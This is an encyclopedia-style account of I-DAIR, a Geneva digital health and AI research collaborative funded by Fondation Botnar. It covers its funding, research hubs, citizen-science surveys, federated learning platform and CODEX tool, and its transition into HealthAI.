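# I-DAIR, the digital health and AI research collaborative backed by Fondation Botnar: its work and its change into HealthAI

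## How I-DAIR was founded, funded and planned

The International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR) was a Geneva organisation that aimed to help researchers use data and artificial intelligence (AI) for health, especially in small states and in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). It began in 2019 as a project at a Geneva university institute, with money from Fondation Botnar, a Swiss foundation for the wellbeing of young people, and became a separate legal foundation in October 2022. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, led it until mid-2022, when he became the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology. Since October 2023, the same legal foundation has worked on the regulation of AI in health under the name HealthAI.

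Medical AI needs large collections of patient data, computers to process them and skilled people. I-DAIR's founders thought that too much of this was concentrated in a few countries and companies. Mehdi Snène, who followed Gill as interim chief executive, described the problem most fully in *CEO Report 2022-2023* (Snène, 2023). He pointed to the US$93.5 billion that private companies put into AI in 2021, and warned that governments and public universities could lose all say over the technology. I-DAIR had also tried to measure the gap between countries by counting patents. According to its *Annual Report 2021* (2021), China held more than 47% of the world's patents in digital health and AI, the United States almost 25%, and Africa and the Middle East together about 1%. Patents are at best a rough guide to who has the data and the skills, though, since the same count gave Western, Northern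 and Southern Europe under 2.5% combined, despite the strength of European medical research.

A country of five million people may have too few cases of a disease to train a reliable model on its own records. Pooling records with other countries would help, but its health ministry may not want a foreign government or a technology company to run the pool. I-DAIR wanted to run it instead. *Digital Health & AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR)*, the project page of its host, the Geneva Graduate Institute, described this role as a "neutral trusted platform".

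### From a UN panel to a Geneva project

The idea grew out of UN work on digital technology. In July 2018 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. The panel delivered its report on 10 June 2019. According to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, Gill and Jovan Kurbalija jointly led the panel's secretariat, each as Executive Director.

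The secretariat title is the accurate one, since Gates and Ma led the panel, but other sources describe Gill's post more loosely. The United Nations (2025) calls him "Executive Director and Co-Lead" of the panel itself in a biography, and GESDA's *I-DAIR launches its incubation phase* calls him the panel's "former co-Director". GESDA, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, is a foundation that brings scientists and diplomats together on emerging technologies.

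The panel influenced I-DAIR only in a general way. Its recommendations came under five headings, on matters such as human rights and digital trust, none of which names health. The push for a health project came from Fondation Botnar. According to the foundation's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), it convened the effort and GESDA then added its support. The Geneva Graduate Institute, which teaches international relations and development, took the project into its Global Health Centre. Work started in September 2019, three months after the panel reported.

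Gill's team spent the first months consulting on what an international body could add to national research efforts, which health problems to start with and who would pay. GESDA organised scientific meetings and a review of the plans by 15 experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. GESDA reported that the reviewers saw potential and global relevance in the project and recommended ways to develop it. Matthias Egger, a member of GESDA's board, chaired the review, so it is better read as advice from a supporter than as an independent test.

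On 13 October 2020 I-DAIR held an online event to launch what it called its incubation phase, a trial period hosted by the Geneva Graduate Institute. The institute's *Launch of the International Digital Health & AI Research Collaborative* (2020) lists speakers including Marcel Tanner, a board member of Fondation Botnar, and Soumya Swaminathan, chief scientist of the World Health Organization (WHO), who later joined I-DAIR's board. The heads of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics also spoke. Their institutions and WHO were among the first partners.

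This sequence explains why some sources give 2019 as the start and others 2020. The project dates from September 2019. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *New International Digital Health & Artificial Intelligence Research Collaborative (I-DAIR)* (2020) puts the start of incubation at the October launch, while Snène counted it from August 2020. However, the host and the funder were already calling the 2019 work "incubation".

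### Fondation Botnar and the other funders

Fondation Botnar, a Basel foundation established in 2003, continues the philanthropy of Marcela and Octav Botnar. It aims to improve the health and wellbeing of children and young people in fast-growing cities. It had assets of about CHF 3.9 billion at the end of 2020 and awarded CHF 64.8 million in grants that year.

Fondation Botnar's reasons for funding I-DAIR had more to do with governance than with technology. Its project page, *International Digital Health & Artificial Intelligence Research Collaborative (I-DAIR)*, starts with the next wave of mobile phone users, most of them young and living in LMICs. Digital services could bring them healthcare that they now lack, but without responsible governance, companies or criminals could exploit their data, and marginalised groups could fall further behind. In the foundation's report for 2019, its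 policy officer, Ulla Jasper, added that the datasets behind new tools may be skewed because so much health data comes from rich countries. She expected I-DAIR's research to find gaps in existing policy. The pandemic had added another reason by October 2020, when Stefan Germann, the foundation's chief executive, spoke in Fondation Botnar's *New International Digital Health & Artificial Intelligence Research Collaborative (I-DAIR)* (2020) of the need for large datasets to spot threats to public health.

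The foundation reasoned that young people would benefit indirectly and only later, if the tools and rules of digital health turned out better than they otherwise would have.

In 2019, Fondation Botnar gave the Graduate Institute CHF 335,000 for I-DAIR, to cover 2019 and 2020. Fondation Botnar's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) lists a further CHF 7 million for 2020 to 2022, which went to the Graduate Institute's own foundation because I-DAIR was not yet a legal entity. This was Fondation Botnar's biggest research grant of the year and about 11% of everything it awarded.

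The same list contains another CHF 5 million under I-DAIR's name, but that money went to EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, for a "COVID-19 Real Time Epidemiology I-DAIR Pathfinder" from 2021 to 2023. It was part of the CHF 20 million that Fondation Botnar (2020) committed to Covid-19 research in spring 2020. The ISI Foundation's *COVID-19 Real Time Epidemiology I-DAIR Pathfinder* describes work on proximity tracing and the prediction of epidemics from data. The project shared a theme with I-DAIR, but Snène counted only the CHF 7 million as Fondation Botnar's support for the incubation phase.

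Other funders came in later and with less.

| Funder | Date | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Fondation Botnar | 2019 | CHF 335,000 for 2019–2020 |
| Fondation Botnar | 2020 | CHF 7 million for 2020–2022 |
| Wellcome Trust | May 2021 | GBP 2 million |
| Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation | December 2021 | Letter of commitment, no published sum |
| International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Canada | July 2022 | CAD 1.2 million over four years |

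Wellcome, a large British medical charity, helped to fund the whole incubation phase with a grant worth roughly CHF 2.5 million at 2021 exchange rates. Fondation Botnar therefore supplied about three quarters of the general funding. IDRC, a public body that funds research in developing countries, paid for a single project, which I-DAIR said was meant to improve practice in responsible and gender-responsive AI for health in low- and middle-income countries. None of the 30 new grants in Fondation Botnar's *Our Year 2021* (2021) went to I-DAIR. I-DAIR's main grant was due to end in 2022, so it had about two years to find another funder.

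### A "distributed CERN"

I-DAIR described itself as a "distributed CERN" for digital health. CERN is the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva where European states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. Gill's team wanted to share costs and talent in the same way but without a single site, because hospitals often cannot send patient records abroad and many governments would not want them to. I-DAIR therefore planned to leave the data in place and use federated learning, in which several sites train one model by exchanging model updates. I-DAIR summarized the plan as "Data stays local but knowledge serves everyone." A central institute would have been simpler to manage, but it would probably have drawn data and good researchers out of the countries that I-DAIR meant to help.

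Unlike CERN, which rests on a treaty and is paid for by its member states every year, I-DAIR had a few years of philanthropic money. Snène set out a plan to close that gap with a fund of US$200–300 million over five years. Philanthropic foundations could give up to US$100 million and governments the rest, including US$35–40 million from the small states and LMICs among the founders. I-DAIR defined small states as countries with fewer than 10 million people, whatever their income, because it reasoned that they gain most from pooling.

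I-DAIR worked through hubs rather than a central laboratory. The hubs were existing research centres that agreed to carry out its work in their country or region. Two or more hubs would agree on a common definition of a health problem and then study it with their own data, experts and clinics. In October 2020 Fondation Botnar named Geneva, Nairobi, New Delhi, Singapore and Tunis as the first five hubs. Santiago and Johannesburg were added by the end of 2021. The hosts were mostly universities, but also included the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi and a Chilean non-profit that several universities had formed to work on health information systems. Four of the seven hubs were in low- and middle-income countries. Fondation Botnar's project page also lists Cambodia and Mumbai, but I-DAIR's annual reports never listed them as hubs.

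I-DAIR spread quickly and cheaply by using existing centres, but a centre with its own funders and programme has little reason to put I-DAIR's work first. The arrangement seems to have needed fixing by the second half of 2022, when Snène was redefining the role of the hubs and proposed specific funding for groups of three or more that worked together.

What the hubs would work on came from the consultations of 2019 and 2020, which produced ten priority research areas. I-DAIR called them PathFinders and kept seven for the incubation phase:

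- real-time epidemiology and dashboards, for following and predicting outbreaks
- the Global Research Map, a survey of who does what in digital health and AI
- digital architectures and data interoperability, so that health systems can exchange data
- digital innovations in health systems
- benchmarking, meaning agreed ways to judge digital health tools
- bridging research and practice, which covered training and research infrastructure
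- governance of AI and data for health

It left out a genomics and disease atlas, a responsible ecosystem for private companies, and mental health. I-DAIR published no reason for the choice, but it probably lacked the capacity to do more, since even in 2022 it had only five employees and eleven consultants. Seven areas were still a lot for a group that size. The omission of mental health is odd because Fondation Botnar, which funded I-DAIR, had held an event on adolescent mental health in London in October 2019, and the subject is more clearly linked to young people than most of the seven areas that stayed.

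Finally, I-DAIR chose not to be a UN platform, despite its origins. It involved UN bodies as partners from the start, including WHO, UNICEF and the UN International Computing Centre. It did not publish its reasons, but independence has some clear advantages. An independent body can bring in companies and universities on equal terms with governments, and it can start before member states have agreed on a mandate. The disadvantage was that no government had any duty to fund I-DAIR or use its results.

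### Early targets and the first counts

The expected date of I-DAIR's full launch moved back repeatedly. On its early project page, the Geneva Graduate Institute expected the launch in the second half of 2021. By October 2020 the partners were giving 2022 as the date, and Snène later gave 2023.

At the end of 2021, I-DAIR set two firmer targets for 2022, which were to have nine hubs by the end of the year and to become an independent entity. It missed the first. I-DAIR's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) reports seven hubs, the same number as a year before and far short of the long-term ambition of 35 to 40. I-DAIR met the second target, at least formally, when it registered under Swiss law in October 2022. It planned to run its own operations from February 2023, after leaving the Graduate Institute.

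The number of partners grew more easily. At the end of 2021 I-DAIR had signed memoranda of understanding with 39 partners in 20 countries. Its annual report gives two totals for the end of 2022, 47 in the opening summary and 45 in the chapter on partnerships. In that chapter I-DAIR also wrote that it had added seven partners during the year, which would make 46. The total of 45 has better support, because the percentages in the report's chart of partners by region convert to whole numbers of partners with a total of 45 but not with 47.

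A memorandum of understanding records that two organisations intend to work together, but it does not normally oblige either to spend money or share data. I-DAIR used the word "partner" even more loosely, with 64 partners in the summary for 2022. WHO was on the first list of partners in October 2020 but signed its memorandum only on 7 July 2022, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *WHO and I-DAIR to Partner for International Research in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The IDRC grant of the same month, by contrast, came with a budget and four years of work to deliver.

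## Convening researchers and running studies with partners in the Global South

In I-DAIR's pandemic work, researchers from several countries agreed on a set of questions, collected data together and published results in a peer-reviewed journal.

### The Scientific Working Group

In 2021 I-DAIR brought together a Scientific Working Group of 32 scientists and civil society representatives from 17 countries, about half of them low- or middle-income, to plan a global scheme for detecting and responding to outbreaks. The group worked under the PathFinder on real-time epidemiology. According to I-DAIR, the whole group met twice that year, and its sub-groups met at least twice a month from June. I-DAIR also worked with IQVIA, a health data company, on an investment case that included a calculator for adding up the cost of the scheme's parts.

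In 2022 the group settled on four priorities for research:

- finding unusual sources of data with the help of AI, and following groups of people over time so that the data represent populations fairly
- building models that other researchers can find and reuse, and to which citizens can contribute
- designing charts and maps for different audiences, and better ways for researchers, governments and citizens to communicate
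- governance of data and AI, together with training and infrastructure

I-DAIR expected to need five to ten years for all of this, although its main grant was due to end that year.

It began by inviting papers on the four priorities for a special collection with Frontiers, a publisher of scientific journals. The collection's editorial, *A digitally-enabled, science-based global pandemic preparedness and response scheme* (Tan, Wong and colleagues, 2024), describes six papers. Two used Twitter posts, one to gather the public's ideas for ending the pandemic and the other to compare attitudes to vaccines in South Africa's three largest cities. Two more dealt with converting African health data to a common format. The other two covered adapting AI models to local conditions and the resilience of countries along China's Belt and Road route. None of the six seems to be mainly about charts or communication,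 the third priority. The call was open to researchers worldwide, so a good deal of the work in the collection would probably have happened anyway.

The group argued for citizen science in *A call for citizen science in pandemic preparedness and response*, a 2022 review of 58 articles by Tan, Agrawal and colleagues. The reviewers defined citizen science as public participation in all aspects of research, including choosing the problem and using the results. They compared existing projects with a five-step scale of engagement (inform, consult, involve, co-create, empower) and found that most efforts to gather data with the public stopped at the first two steps. In Sri Lanka, for example, an app called Mo-Buzz let people report dengue symptoms and mosquito breeding sites, and could send them maps and alerts in return. The public had much less part in building models, and designers of charts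 often consulted users only once a system was running. The reviewers warned that communities that only hand over data could be exploited for private profit.

They hoped that fuller participation would build trust, and cited an analysis that linked higher trust, both in government and between people, to lower Covid-19 infection rates and higher acceptance of vaccines. This correlation does not show that involving people in research makes them more trusting. The review covered only articles in English and did not set out to measure the effects of citizen science, so it is more a case for doing the research than evidence that the approach works.

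### The nine-country survey

I-DAIR then asked people in nine countries in Asia and Africa whether they knew about citizen science and wanted to take part. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues reported the results in *Building citizen science intelligence for outbreak preparedness and response* (*BMJ Global Health*, 2024). Fondation Botnar paid for the study through I-DAIR.

Between October 2022 and June 2023, local civil society groups surveyed 2,912 adults through digital platforms such as WhatsApp or by visiting homes, workplaces and schools. They recruited from the general public, young people, community health workers, and marginalised or indigenous groups, including people living with HIV or tuberculosis. Participants first said whether they had heard of citizen science. They were then shown a video or infographic explaining the idea and answered questions about their experience, their interest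 and what might stop them from taking part. The researchers used the answers to place each person on a scale of readiness, from being unaware of citizen science in outbreaks to having taken part in it. In each country, four focus groups of six to eight people discussed the reasons in more depth.

| Country | Participants | Rural | With internet access | Had heard of citizen science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
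| Bangladesh | 280 | 73% | 64% | 13% |
| India | 280 | 96% | 65% | 1% |
| Indonesia | 371 | 34% | 92% | 18% |
| Nepal | 281 | 7% | 96% | 30% |
| Philippines | 468 | 50% | 80% | 12% |
| Cameroon | 291 | 24% | 74% | 5% |
| Kenya | 251 | 18% | 70% | 15% |
| Uganda | 395 | 53% | 26% | 32% |
| Zimbabwe | 295 | 38% | 79% | 46% |

About 81% of participants had never heard of citizen science, but after the researchers explained it, 44% said they had taken part in it during an outbreak. In Zimbabwe, 62% were at the highest stage of readiness, while in Bangladesh, 94% were at the lowest.

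The figure of 44% is hard to interpret, because many people seem to have understood participation very broadly, counting help that was useful in the pandemic but mostly wasn't research. In *Community perceptions of citizen science approach in pandemic preparedness and response*, Kumar, Hauter and colleagues (2025) analysed the focus groups from the five Asian countries, with 130 participants. Asked how they had been involved in the response to Covid-19, 72% described following government rules, such as wearing masks and keeping their distance. "When they said stay at home, we exactly stayed at home", one Indian participant said. Others had downloaded a contact-tracing app or delivered food to neighbours.

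About 76% of respondents said they would take part in future projects through digital platforms if they had a phone and internet access. The figure ranged from 96% in Zimbabwe to 37% in Uganda, where only about a quarter of the sample was online. About 41% said they would need more training to take part digitally, and about 43% said they would need it to take part on paper or in person, so the technology itself may not be the main obstacle. Focus groups in every country worried that digital projects would leave out people without devices or digital skills. They also mentioned power cuts, expensive data and the risk of leaks.

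When asked what would influence their decision, 53% chose being part of a community or social network as the most important social factor, and 48% chose easily understood language as the most important cultural factor. Learning something new was the top incentive for 36%, and money was for 16%. Kenyan participants said they felt discouraged when nobody told them the outcome of a project.

The answers only partly fit the Working Group's theory. I-DAIR's researchers saw the public as equal contributors and trust as an important result. Participants mostly saw themselves as assistants to scientists, with knowledge passing from experts to the public, and very few mentioned trust. Tan and colleagues revised their definition of citizen science to reflect these views but still included trust. They had some grounds for this, since people in the focus groups raised mistrust of organisers as a concern.

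The survey is a better guide to the kinds of obstacles people face than to differences between countries. The Indian sample was almost entirely rural, the Nepalese sample was mostly urban, and nearly three quarters of the Kenyan participants were women. The Kenyan sample also fell short of the target of 280 people, and the researchers found it hard to recruit elderly people. One of the more surprising findings was that people with basic phones in Zimbabwe and the Philippines were readier to take part than people with smartphones. Tan and colleagues suggested that owners of basic phones more often belong to marginalised groups that want to be heard. But they had chosen not to record who belonged to such groups, so they could not test this explanation or analyse the groups separately.

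The two papers also differ on how focus group members were chosen. Tan and colleagues wrote that they sampled them at random from survey participants who had agreed to further research, while Kumar and colleagues wrote that staff of local organisations selected them from the same pool to represent particular groups. Deliberate selection is normal in this kind of research, but it means that percentages from the focus groups should not be applied to whole populations.

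### Modelling an outbreak with local people

I-DAIR's second field project concerned the part of citizen science that the Working Group had found least developed in health. I-DAIR wanted patients, health workers, officials and other local people in Brazil, Vietnam and Kenya to help build a model of an outbreak. The model was meant to help work out how to manage patients and resources in a hospital and the communities around it.

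The pilot used companion modelling, in which researchers and local people develop a model together, often using a role-playing game. It was meant to produce an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals who each follow simple rules. Researchers can change the rules, such as how people respond to a new health policy, and see how the whole system changes. Serge Stinckwich, head of research at the United Nations University's institute in Macau, led the project team, and I-DAIR funded the work. United Nations University's *Building Citizen Science Intelligence for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2023) describes the pilot as part of a five-year project with several stages.

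I-DAIR's *Annual Report 2023* confirms that workshops took place in all three countries. Participants played *The Citizen Outbreak Responder*, a game written for the project that let them experience an outbreak from several points of view. I-DAIR reported that the workshops contributed to an agent-based model that policymakers could use. Stinckwich and Sylvia Muyingo, of the African Population and Health Research Center in Nairobi, were to present the work in September 2023 at an online session hosted by I-DAIR, according to United Nations University's *Building citizen science intelligence for outbreak response using the companion modelling approach*.

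There appears to be no peer-reviewed paper on the pilot's results. I-DAIR did not report how many people attended the workshops, how well the model matched real outbreaks or whether any hospital or ministry used it. In 2022 I-DAIR also planned an open-source platform for modelling online with larger groups, but it did not mention the platform in its report for 2023.

The most detailed criticism may come from inside the institute in Macau that led the pilot. In *A Constructive Approach to Participatory Computerised Modelling*, Gatzweiler, Antonaccio and Rutirasiri (2023) wrote about an exercise they had recently observed. They did not name I-DAIR, but they probably meant this project, because the exercise had the same purpose and method as the pilot and two of the three worked at the institute.

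Gatzweiler and colleagues objected that the organisers treated people mainly as a source of behavioural data. Specialists built the model separately, assuming that individuals act in their own interest, though people in a crisis may put others first. Participants did not define the problem themselves or stay together long enough to become a community that could act on the results. Gatzweiler and colleagues recommended that groups new to modelling start with nothing decided in advance and first work out what problems they share.

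A year earlier, I-DAIR's Working Group had likewise called on researchers to define problems together with communities. Yet I-DAIR and its partners chose the topic of hospital resources before they trained the local facilitators who would run the workshops. This left local people with less influence than the Working Group had wanted. The choice is still defensible, since a shared question makes three countries easier to compare and a short pilot needs some limits.

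### The Global Research Map

The Global Research Map, an interactive website on research, patents and investment in digital health and AI, was the first PathFinder project to produce a report. I-DAIR released the map on 24 November 2021, at an event with 41 people in the room and 108 online. I-DAIR used AI to help analyse the data, and it also assessed countries' national digital health strategies. It then grouped comparable countries rather than ranking them, because it wanted countries to see their own potential and find others to work with.

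I-DAIR used patent counts from this map to show the gap between countries. It reported that high-income countries and LMICs had a similar number overall, but that China held 76% of the LMIC total. "Similar" is a loose description, because China also held more than 47% of the world total, so LMICs together must have had about 62% of all patents. The other LMICs had about 15%. An average for all LMICs would therefore have hidden most of the gap that I-DAIR was set up to close.

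Counts like these measure activity that leaves a formal record. Companies file patents where the law allows them and where filing is profitable, and both conditions vary by country. Europe, for example, restricts patents on software as such. Many patents never lead to a product, and a clinic can improve its care with free software and no patent. Counts of papers are similarly skewed towards researchers who have the time and money to publish. Neither count measures whether a tool works or whether patients benefit.

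I-DAIR released a second edition of its map, on mental health and wellbeing, on 10 October 2022. It used natural language processing (software that analyses text) to sort 2.5 million scientific articles, and made the dataset and search tools public. I-DAIR found that publications on mental health, including those on digital treatment, grew rapidly in 2020 and 2021, then fell significantly in 2022. The growth is plausible because the pandemic pushed care online, but the fall is less certain because the map came out before the end of 2022 and databases take time to add new articles.

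The map also led WHO to commission a similar tool from I-DAIR for research on traditional medicine. I-DAIR showed a prototype at WHO's first global summit on the subject in 2023 and completed the agreement at the end of that year.

### Smaller studies in India, Singapore, Nepal and Tunisia

I-DAIR's study of antibiotic prescribing attracted press attention. Overuse of antibiotics helps bacteria become resistant, and software could help doctors choose when to prescribe them and which to use. I-DAIR reprinted a passage by Sarah Neville of the *Financial Times*, who wrote that authorities in Singapore and India had agreed to share national resistance data for research and were jointly working on an algorithm to analyse the data. On the same page, I-DAIR described a much more modest project, in which it had partnered with hospitals in the two countries and interviewed clinicians about whether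 they would accept an AI system that advised on prescriptions.

The interviews were the first phase of the project, meant to guide the design of a future system, so the newspaper seems to have described the plan as though it were already under way. I-DAIR did not correct this impression and presented the passage as recognition of a model of international data sharing. It expected first results from the interviews in April 2023 but did not mention the project in its report for that year.

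In Nepal, I-DAIR worked with partners from India, Kenya and Nepal on maternal and child health. They studied the existing information system and asked whether people were ready for a single platform with an app for mothers and a dashboard for community health workers. In preliminary results from 2022, they found that the existing system did not meet the needs of staff or patients and that communities lacked up-to-date data for planning. Pregnant women wanted a way to exchange messages with health professionals. I-DAIR finished the assessment but did not report building the platform.

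The project on patient-reported outcomes produced working software. These outcomes are patients' own accounts of their symptoms and quality of life, which doctors usually collect with questionnaires. I-DAIR wanted to make collecting them easier with AI, connected devices and adaptive tests that choose each question based on earlier answers. Its partners on the project were the Christian Medical College in Vellore and the Tata Memorial Centre in Kolkata, both in India, and the Razi Hospital in Manouba, Tunisia. By the end of 2022, I-DAIR had ethical approval for trials in cancer, radiotherapy and neurodegenerative disease. In 2023 it installed the software at the two Indian centres, trained staff there and released the code as open source. I-DAIR expected the first clinical results in mid-2024.

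The project in Punjab and Nagaland changed the most. It began in 2021 as Open Health, with visits to communities in the two Indian states to find out what kept people from getting care and whether they wanted digital services. I-DAIR then planned a cluster-randomised trial in Punjab, Nagaland and Kenya to test a set of digital and paper tools for involving people in their own healthcare. The trial would have randomly assigned whole communities either to receive the tools or to serve as a comparison, which could have given I-DAIR much stronger evidence than a survey.

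In 2022, however, Punjab's health secretary asked I-DAIR to focus on the mental health of children and young people. I-DAIR agreed and planned to start in January 2023, with a framework for digital support to test in Punjab's schools. The new topic was closer to Fondation Botnar's interest in young people, and it brought back a subject I-DAIR had left out of its first seven PathFinders. I-DAIR never reported that the original trial took place, and its report for 2023 does not mention the school project, so it is unclear whether either started.

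I-DAIR also compared how health systems had exchanged data during the pandemic, in a study coordinated by partners in South Africa, Tunisia and the Philippines. It planned to publish the full results in 2023.

### Digital skills and the agreement with WHO

In March 2022, I-DAIR and WHO set up a steering committee and two working groups for a Digital Health Competency Framework, a list of the knowledge and skills people need to use digital technology in health. The framework built on work that WHO's regional office for Africa had started in 2019. In July 2022, the two organisations signed a memorandum that covered training and the ethics of AI.

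The framework was meant for policymakers, people who plan or run digital health projects, health workers and patients. Governments and universities could use it to design courses or decide what staff they needed. In 2022 one of the working groups, which had more than 60 members, drafted the main subject areas and the first statements of what a competent person should be able to do. By the end of 2023 more than 170 people had joined the work.

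I-DAIR began offering training before the framework was ready. It arranged for researchers and officials from Kenya, Botswana and Chile to take an existing 11-week online course on planning national digital health systems. In 2023, I-DAIR and its Chilean partner, the National Center for Health Information Systems, enrolled another 100 people, including learners from Chile and eight other Latin American countries in the first Spanish version of the course.

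The framework took longer than planned. I-DAIR had intended to release a draft with WHO at the World Health Assembly in May 2023 and to publish the final version under both organisations' names. At the end of 2023, I-DAIR still described it as a draft and expected it to be published in 2024, after further review by WHO's experts.

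## Building the distributed research platform and tools for responsible AI

I-DAIR saw a lack of hardware, software and skills as the main barriers to health AI in many countries. Its answer was a distributed research platform, a network of local computers (nodes) and shared cloud services. Hospitals and research centres would use it to train models together through federated learning, without handing over their patient records. Snène put the platform first among his three objectives at the board's first meeting in September 2022, according to I-DAIR's *First Board Meeting* (2022).

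### How federated learning works

In the usual form of federated learning, a coordinator and several sites repeat the same steps:

1. The coordinator sends every site the same starting model.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records.
3. Each site sends back the changes to the model's parameters, and keeps the records.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, giving more weight to sites with more records, and sends out the improved model.

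As an illustration, suppose that two hospitals want to estimate a single parameter, the share of patients who respond to a drug. Site A has 800 records and arrives at 0.50. Site B has 200 records and arrives at 0.70. The coordinator weights each estimate by the number of records behind it:

(800 × 0.50 + 200 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 0.54

The hospitals would have found the same figure by pooling their records, since 400 patients at site A and 140 at site B make 540 out of 1,000. But real models can have millions of parameters that depend on one another, so a single round of averaging rarely matches the result of pooling, and the sites usually need many rounds.

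If the drug really does work better for site B's patients, perhaps because they are younger, the combined figure of 0.54 is close to the truth for site A but far off for site B. This is a problem for a body like I-DAIR, because the site with few records would often be in a small or poor country. Site B could adjust the shared model on its own records afterwards, but it joined the network because it had too few of them.

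Keeping the records at each site does not guarantee privacy either. Suppose site B adds one patient and its estimate rises from 0.700 to 0.701. Anyone who sees this change and knows who the new patient was can tell that the drug worked for them. The sites can encrypt their updates so that the coordinator sees only the total, but if there are only two sites, site A can still work out site B's update by subtracting its own from the total. The sites can also add random noise, but this makes the model less accurate, especially where there are few records.

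Finally, the sites have to record the same things in the same way. If one hospital records whether a patient smokes and another records cigarettes per day, averaging their models' parameters gives a meaningless result. Many research centres convert their records to a shared format such as the OMOP Common Data Model, which standardises the structure and vocabulary of the data. The conversion is slow, and each site has to complete it before joint training can start.

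These problems have kept federated learning in health mostly at the pilot stage, so I-DAIR was attempting something that even well-funded health systems had not yet made routine. Nieroda, Fenoglio and colleagues, in *Open Health Digital Research Platform*, describe existing pilots and platforms as fragmented and often lacking common standards. Australia, for example, has no shared infrastructure or agreed designs for new networks in health, according to ARDC's *Frontier Federated Machine Learning Capacity Building for Australia*, which describes a national project to supply them.

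### The "AI lab in a box" and the shared cloud

Each node, which I-DAIR called an "AI lab in a box", consisted of a workstation and software. I-DAIR wanted the nodes to be easy to set up and able to work alone or together. Snène promised users full control of their data and no hidden data costs. Wellcome helped pay for the early design work.

Two programs would let people who were not computer scientists use the nodes. CODEX ("code-less experience") lets a researcher train a model through menus instead of writing a program. PALEX ("personalised and assistive learning experience") would teach medical students and researchers to understand their data before they used CODEX.

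Owners could choose to connect their nodes to a cloud in Geneva run by the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC). UNICC had accepted I-DAIR as a user organisation in February 2021 (UNICC, 2021). I-DAIR preferred UNICC to a commercial provider because it wanted a neutral host. The cloud would distribute software updates and store data that owners were willing to share. It would also hold registries of finished models, which researchers elsewhere could try out on local data. People without a node could use the cloud directly.

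Snène wanted I-DAIR to assess the models as well as store them, and described this role as "a sort of global regulator" for open-source AI in health. I-DAIR had no legal power over anyone's software, so its assessments would have mattered only as far as researchers and governments trusted them.

I-DAIR planned to start with three partner nodes, at the African Population and Health Research Center (APHRC) in Nairobi, the Razi Hospital in Manouba and the Christian Medical College in Vellore. Once these worked, it meant to add 20 more within two years and reach 50 by the end of the fourth year. The development team was small for a network of that size, with five engineers employed through a Tunisian contractor and three more being recruited.

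I-DAIR tailored the three nodes to different work. Nairobi would analyse public health data, Manouba would study medical images of neurological conditions, and Vellore would use its node for clinical work and teaching. This made each node more useful to its owner but left the three with no obvious model to train together, because federated learning needs every site to hold the same kind of data. Snène seems to have seen this problem, as he told the board in September 2022 that I-DAIR would look for seven to ten medical schools or research institutes and define common projects with them.

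### Nodes in Geneva and Nairobi

I-DAIR assembled a node at its Geneva headquarters in 2022 and tested it by building a model for pandemic predictions. The team collected the data, stored them in a private repository and trained the model several times on the node's graphics processor. It then published the model to a registry, from which users could run it through a web service or a graphical interface. The parts worked together on one machine, but a test on one node could not show whether federated learning worked. I-DAIR did not report how accurate the predictions were.

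At a meeting of the G20's health working group in January 2023, I-DAIR called for technologies such as federated learning to protect countries' control over their health data. Its *Progress report* (2023), which reprints the statement, lists only the Geneva node as installed.

The node in Nairobi followed later in 2023. I-DAIR installed a high-performance workstation with the first release of CODEX, so APHRC's public health researchers could build and use models without sending their data elsewhere. APHRC's data scientists could also use the machine for projects that needed more computing power. A researcher from APHRC had joined I-DAIR at the end of 2022 to help design the system around the centre's needs.

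I-DAIR described two separate machines as its first node, one in Geneva in its annual report for 2022 and one in Nairobi in its report for 2023. The Geneva node, in I-DAIR's own office, was the first it built, and the Nairobi node appears to have been the first at a partner institution.

Snène had planned to have nodes running in Switzerland, Kenya, Tunisia and India by September 2023. I-DAIR did not mention PALEX or the Tunisian and Indian nodes in its report for that year, although the hospital in Vellore did receive the software for patient-reported outcomes.

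The cloud doesn't seem to have opened either. In February 2023 I-DAIR was still discussing with UNICC which services to include, and it expected to test its software on the cloud by mid-year. By the end of 2023 it had reported neither the test nor an opening. Nodes can train a model together without a central cloud if one of them acts as coordinator, but I-DAIR also reported no training across two or more nodes in that period. It built parts of a distributed platform, but there is no evidence that they worked together.

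Funding and a change of leadership probably explain much of this. Ricardo Baptista Leite became chief executive in May 2023 and told the board in July that the main grants would end in the second quarter of 2024. According to I-DAIR's *Report of the Third Board Meeting* (2023), by July he had ended or cut back every project commitment that was not contractually binding. The minutes do not list the projects, so it is unclear whether they included the remaining nodes and the cloud.

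### CODEX and its successor

CODEX did better than the rest of the platform. I-DAIR showed an early version, after three months of development, at the annual meeting in Nairobi of INSPIRE, a network that APHRC hosts. According to APHRC's *Data Science Program* (2019), INSPIRE brings together about 20 sites in eastern, western and southern Africa that follow the health of local populations over time, and promotes joint analysis without moving the data. I-DAIR reported using the meeting only to present CODEX, although such a network would have been a natural place to try federated learning.

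I-DAIR collected comments from CODEX users in March 2023 and added features for drawing charts and explaining a model's results. In September it used CODEX to introduce pharmacy students to machine learning at a world congress. I-DAIR made the first official release of CODEX in the last quarter of 2023 and promised to make it open source in early 2024.

Cygu, Kiragga and Deak, who developed the program, reported in *I-DAIR CODEX* that it substantially reduced the time needed to build a predictive model, and that all the public health researchers who gave feedback thought it suited their work. But researchers at APHRC had helped choose its features, so a good reception there is weak evidence that it would suit people elsewhere.

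It is unclear whether I-DAIR released the code as promised, but APHRC has published the code of a very similar program. APHRC's *Low-/No- code platform for AI/ML* covers the steps from uploading and cleaning data to comparing models and putting one into use. Steve Cygu, the first author of the CODEX paper, maintains the platform, though its page does not mention CODEX.

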